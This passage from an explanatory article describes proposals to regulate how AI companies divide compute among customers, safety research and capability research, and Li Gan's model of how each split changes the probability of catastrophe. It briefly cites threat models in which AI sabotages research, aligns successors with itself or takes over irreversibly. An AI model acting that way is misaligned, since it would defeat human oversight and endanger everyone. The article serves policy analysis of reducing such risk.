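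| Option | Example figure | Reason for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves outside customers | Needs almost no preparation | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Auditors can check shares | Buys most of its extra time while models are still weak |
| Older models for AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months ago | Delays the point at which AI could sabotage research or align its successors with itself | Auditors must decide which AI activity counts as research |
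| Cap on risk | Less than 1% a month for each company | Rewards anything that lowers risk, such as safer but less efficient designs | Depends on assessors' judgment |

The AI Futures Project considers the cap ideal if governments can run it well, but also the hardest option to run well. The 1 per cent figure comes from a worked example that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone the group calls the Automated Coder. If development continues at full speed, AI outperforms the top human experts at virtually every mental task 18 months later, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. Good risk assessment cuts that chance to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China, which the group thinks would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Divided among three companies, the remaining risk is roughly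 1 per cent per company per month. The group admits that this is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The minimum shares of compute, 25 per cent for safety and 70 per cent for customers, leave only 5 per cent for capability research. A company that had been using 50 per cent for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers would have to cut capability research by 45 percentage points. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model around the same worked example to ask whether customers should give up the compute instead.

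### How the model works

Gan follows one company through the 18 months. At full speed it puts a share x of its compute into capability research (50 per cent), s into safety research (5 per cent) and i into serving customers (45 per cent). Capability, F, rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the end:

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months. φ(F) is the productivity of research at each level of capability, and it rises tenfold because better models are better research assistants. Because of the square root, halving x only slows research to about 71 per cent of its speed. That delays the end by only 4.1 months, since the company reaches the later stages with more chips.

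Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = 0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)]

Half of the learning at the usual share needs no dedicated compute, for example what a company learns by watching its models in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so quadrupling safety's share from 5 to 20 per cent speeds up learning by only half. Knowledge then lowers the hazard, λ:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

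Here h is the risk from each month spent with models of a given capability, and k is the risk from each step to a stronger model. The earlier models of speed differed over these two kinds of risk. Knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. At the usual 5 per cent share, eight months of safety research halve all later risk.

If H is the total hazard over the period, the probability of catastrophe is again 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 per cent probability means H is about 1.39. Three-quarters of that hazard comes in the last three months, when capability is rising fastest.

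A regulator chooses the shares that make H as small as possible, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival doesn't overtake. The value of services grows with the square root of customers' compute multiplied by the quality of the models. It is an index rather than a sum of money, so the model includes the service customers lose to safety but not the prices they pay.

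### Taking the compute from customers

If research keeps its 50 per cent of compute, the service limit allows safety's share to rise from 5 to 14.8 per cent, with customers' share falling to 35.2 per cent. Nearly tripling safety's compute speeds up learning by only 36 per cent, but the extra knowledge accumulates. By month 15, when most of the danger is still ahead, that knowledge has cut the hazard by a further 37 per cent. Over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 per cent, and every capability still arrives on its original date.

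Doing more of the safety research early achieves more for the same loss of services:

| Policy | Safety share | Customers' share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant shares | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| One change of shares | 25.8% for about 12 months, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Up to eleven changes | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | Under 17% at first, rising to 45% | 51.0% |

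Early safety research protects against nearly all of the danger, because nearly all of it is still to come. It also takes less away from customers, because each percentage point of compute provides less service while the company has fewer chips and weaker models.

This depends on the main model's assumption that early lessons still apply to much stronger models. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, relaxes that assumption for a year-long pause devoted to safety research. The best time for the pause is normally at the start. If half of the early knowledge stops being useful by the end, and stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best time moves to month 9. Amodei's case for slowing down now rather than in 2023 rests on a similar belief about what researchers can learn from stronger models.

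### Customers or capability research

Compute taken from capability research supports the same safety work as compute taken from customers, but it also slows the company's capability progress. Safety knowledge then has longer to build up before each new level of capability, though the world also spends longer exposed to the danger at each level. In the base case, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure, so a point of compute taken from research removes 25 per cent more hazard than a point taken from customers.

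Slower research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research gives up at the end of the period, when Gan assumes it has no more work to do. If customers could immediately use all of that compute, their share would jump from 45 to 95 per cent, and they would lose a lot with every month of delay. They would lose much less if the freed chips turned out to be unsuitable for serving them, because their share would then stay at 45 per cent.

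| Source of the extra safety compute | Hazard removed per unit of lost service if customers end up with 95% | If they end up with 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |

Customers are the better source of extra safety compute if they would end up with more than 63.5 per cent of all compute, and capability research is the better source if they would end up with less. When customers can't use more than 45 per cent, the best constant split is 40.7 per cent for capability research, 14.3 for safety and 45 for customers. This split lowers the probability of catastrophe from 57.7 to 54.8 per cent, with a delay of just over a month. With the best timing of safety research, though, cutting capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point, so at this budget the timing of safety research matters more than where its compute comes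 from.

The choice of source matters more when customers can lose more compute. As their share shrinks, each further percentage point they lose hurts them more. Once the service limit reaches about 30 per cent, taking any further safety compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every chip that the research would eventually have freed.

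The AI Futures Project's minimum shares go much further than any of this. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests a version with 7.7 per cent for capability research and 25 for safety, which extends the 18 months to 30. Under Gan's equations, that split lowers the probability of catastrophe to about 16 per cent. The loss to customers is more than ten times the main service limit, mostly because the best models arrive a year late. Someone who thinks a 75 per cent risk is anywhere near right would probably accept that loss. The main result of 51 per cent shows only what a regulator can achieve while barely inconveniencing customers.

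### Anthropic's accounts

The base case gives capability research half of all compute. When its share is larger, each percentage point is a smaller fraction of that share, so losing one causes less delay. Giving up one point delays the end by about 3.4 days at a share of 50 per cent, and by about 2.3 days at 73 per cent. Gan finds that when the share is above 64 per cent, extra safety compute should come from capability research, however much compute customers could use.

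Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from capability research rather than from customers. At least 73 per cent of the company's compute spending in early 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Customers were already short of compute, since the company reported that demand had historically exceeded its capacity.

The margin is small. The 73 per cent includes free users and Anthropic's own everyday use of its models, and if those accounted for an eighth of it, the research share would fall to the 64 per cent line. Gan cites an estimate that OpenAI, by contrast, put about half of its 2025 compute into research. That is close to the base case, where the answer depends on what customers could do with the freed chips. A single rule about where safety compute should come from could therefore be wrong for some companies.

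### What else reverses the answer

The square root in the capability equation is an assumption about how strongly research speed responds to compute, and Gan also tries other powers. If the power is below 0.31, halving research compute slows research by less than a fifth, so the extra safety compute should come from capability research in every case. If the power is above 0.85, halving research compute slows research by nearly half, so the extra safety compute should come from the compute that serves customers, even if they could never use the freed chips.

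The way the regulator values customer services matters at least as much:

| Effect of quadrupling customers' compute | Break-even share | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| Value rises by 41% | 240% | Capability research |
| Value doubles (base case) | 63.5% | Depends on what customers can use |
| Value rises 2.8 times | 42.9% | Customers |
| Value quadruples | 36.5% | Customers |

If the break-even is above 95 per cent, extra safety compute should always come from capability research, because safety keeps 5 per cent and customers can never have more than the remaining 95. Short-run studies of how buyers respond to AI prices imply that the value of extra compute falls very quickly, which would put the true break-even at or above the top row of the table. Over several years, businesses may find many more uses for cheap AI, which would lower the break-even. Nobody has good long-run estimates,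 so this part of the answer is closer to a choice about whose interests count than to a measurement.

Spillover from safety research to capability affects how much compute safety should get more than where that compute should come from. Suppose five chips doing safety research advance capability as much as one chip doing capability research. If compute moves from customers to safety, better models then arrive slightly sooner, which makes up for part of what customers lost. A regulator who knew this could fit more safety research within the same service limit.

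Gan measures how much that knowledge is worth by having the regulator commit to one fixed split before learning which of 13 versions of safety research is true. The productivity of safety research varies a great deal across the versions, but in the ten without spillover, the fixed split keeps the probability of catastrophe within 0.3 points of its level under the best split chosen with full knowledge. With spillover, the gap reaches 5.9 points at the main service limit. By this measure, finding out whether safety research also advances capability would improve the choice of split more than finding out how productive it is.

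### If safety research achieves little

Moving compute from capability research to safety research can make a catastrophe more likely. If safety research produces no useful knowledge, the company still passes through the same capability levels and takes the same risk at each step, but total risk rises because it spends more months at every level with models nobody can make safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan estimates that the 7.7 and 25 per cent split raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in this case. Requiring companies to use older models for AI research is worse, adding 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

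Capability research is a better source of extra safety compute than customers unless safety research is less than about 16 per cent as productive as the base case assumes. Below that threshold, taking a point of compute from customers removes more hazard. Even at a tenth of the assumed productivity, however, taking the point from capability research still lowers the risk somewhat.

A pause at the very start is an odd exception. In the model, stopping capability research for 12 months lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, because compute quadruples during the pause and the company then moves through the most dangerous levels faster. This assumes moving faster doesn't make each step riskier, which many people would dispute. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, considers chips left idle by an international agreement a danger because they could cause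 a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended.

Whether a government can promise both a cap on risk and a limit on delay also depends on how productive safety research is. Gan sets the cap at about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final models' hazard would be 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. With every chip doing safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the total is about 17 months. A 12-month limit on delay leaves 30 months for this work. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, the work would take more than 30 months, and no policy could meet both limits.

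One policy works if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed level. The company spends the first year only on safety research. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it can follow the original schedule a year late with an eighth of its chips instead of half. It uses the rest for safety until the end. At 69 per cent of the assumed productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of five years' services, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

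### Assumed probabilities and missing rivals

All of these probabilities are assumed or follow from assumptions. The AI Futures Project chose 75 and 40 per cent as an example. Gan then used the drop between them to set how well safety research works, by treating the group's system of risk assessment as a 12-month pause at the start. This is a big interpretive step, and the results depend on it. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50 per cent, the 14.8 per cent safety share would leave a 62.9 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it lowered the risk to 30 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would be 51.7 per cent.

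If the starting probability is 25 per cent instead of 75, the best-timed policy lowers the risk to about 14 per cent, but the break-even point stays at 63.5 per cent. The choice of where to take extra safety compute from therefore doesn't depend on the starting probability, which makes it more robust than any of the risk figures.

The model also counts danger only until AI surpasses human experts, on the grounds that such systems, if people still control them, could help align their successors. If the final AI systems kept posing the same monthly risk, reduced only by further safety research, a safety share of about 14.5 per cent would leave a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the danger continues past that point, 51 per cent is the risk for the first 18 months only.

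The other large omission is competition. The main model has one company and represents its rivals only by the 12-month limit, so they never react to what it does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds two competitors, each of which gains by finishing first. If one of the three companies almost stops capability research, the other two cut their research shares only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction if all three were bound by the same restraint.

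A safety minimum on its own doesn't stop the race either. If all three companies must put 25 per cent of their compute into safety but may use the rest as they like, they put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only to 53.6 per cent. Adding a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1 per cent. The racing model probably exaggerates this, because its companies earn nothing from customers during the race and so have no reason to keep serving them. Gan also set the strength of competition so that racing companies would choose a 50 per cent research share, which builds a hard race into the model. Still, the AI Futures Project's customer minimum is useful here because it limits how much compute companies can put into racing.

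### Auditing the split

No company yet keeps the records an auditor would need to enforce any of these rules. Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to a passage Gan quotes from its filing, and its 6 per cent figure for safety relied on best-effort labels for a single week. An auditor would have to know how much compute goes to research, how much customers use, how much sits idle, and how fast capability is rising. Testing the model itself would also require a measure, which nobody has, of how much a given piece of safety research lowers the hazard.

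To avoid the argument over what counts as safety research, the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results of everything they run on their safety compute, and nearly all of the code. Companies would have little reason to use this compute for capability research, because they would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors with the same access as a senior employee would check that companies had published what they should.

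A company won't put its best model's code into an experiment if it has to publish that code, so some of the safety research might use outdated systems and reveal less about the dangerous ones. The group would let auditors approve exceptions to the publication rule case by case. It would also start the minimum at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capability work instead, and raise it towards 25 per cent once the rules were working. Five per cent is slightly more than the share of total compute that Anthropic's safety research seems to have used in July.

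A company could also evade the customer minimum by "selling" compute to a friendly firm that used it to generate training data and sent the data back. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data.

Even honest audits may be too imprecise for a rule this tight. Dean and Larsen expect an error of around 6 per cent even with strong auditing, which is more than the 5 per cent that the minimum shares leave for capability research. The group itself assumes that safety work would advance capability as much as another 5 per cent of compute would. That doubles effective capability research and, under Gan's square root, makes progress about 41 per cent faster than one would calculate from the official shares. The group therefore wants regulators to measure capability directly and adjust the minimum shares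 if models improve too quickly. It recommends that companies and the government try out a safety minimum of 5 to 20 per cent now, since they still have to work out the details of the publication rules.
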